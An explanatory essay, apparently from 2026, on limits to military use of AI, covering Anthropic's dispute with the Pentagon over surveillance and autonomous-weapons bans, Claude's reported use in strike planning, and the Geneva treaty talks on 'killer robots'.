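Companies can refuse to sell AI for certain uses. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

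The bombing of Iran began the next day, with Claude still helping officers plan strikes. Moffett writes that the American military had also used Claude in its brief war against Venezuela at the start of the year. Neither use clearly crossed Anthropic's limits, because people approved the targets. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not prevent an army from using a model to propose more targets than its officers can check.

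The limits may not be permanent either. According to Mills, Amodei told CBS that month that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. American defence officials have used the same reasoning, and a Russian or Chinese company could too.

A company's limits bind the customers who accept them until the contract ends. They can delay a government that depends on one supplier, and they force it to argue publicly for what it wants. But a government can switch to a competitor with fewer objections, and no company can control what an army does with an open-weight model on its own computers. People would be in charge in any of these cases, but they might be unelected executives, which is a drawback of relying on companies to protect democratic control.

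### The treaty talks in Geneva

Only a treaty could bind several armies at once. Moffett reports that in early September 2026 more than 70 states supported negotiating a treaty to prohibit "killer robots". Their starting point was the text that government experts had drafted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Le Poidevin (2026) reported the same week that resistance from the US and Russia made an agreement doubtful (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

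On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, proposed a timetable. Experts would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and produce a draft protocol by the end of that year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises an article in The Guardian, lists Russia, the United States and Israel among the countries opposed to a timetable. The United States largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with the law of war. The United Kingdom did not support the Irish proposal.

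The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Midway through the week, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted a large majority in favour of binding rules. If all 98 belonged to the treaty, they made up about three-quarters of its 128 members. But the conference could decide only by consensus, so the majority could not adopt binding rules over another member's objection.

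Member countries agreed to spend the next two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument" after talks on killer robots that ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the talks, said the work should establish which weapons the law of war already forbids and which states could regulate. Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

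The agreement commits states to more talks and does not restrict any weapon. Løvold points out that the future instrument's legal status is undecided. It could become a binding protocol or a political declaration, and any member could delay that decision at a later meeting. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that chose to join it.

The states that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere. Governments did this with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, after talks under the same convention produced only partial restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and many destroyed their stockpiles. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their sale and make their use more embarrassing, but it would not bind the armies building the most advanced ones.

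Fear of those armies could also weaken the commitment of states that did join. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving the mine treaty because they now believed they might need mines against a Russian invasion.
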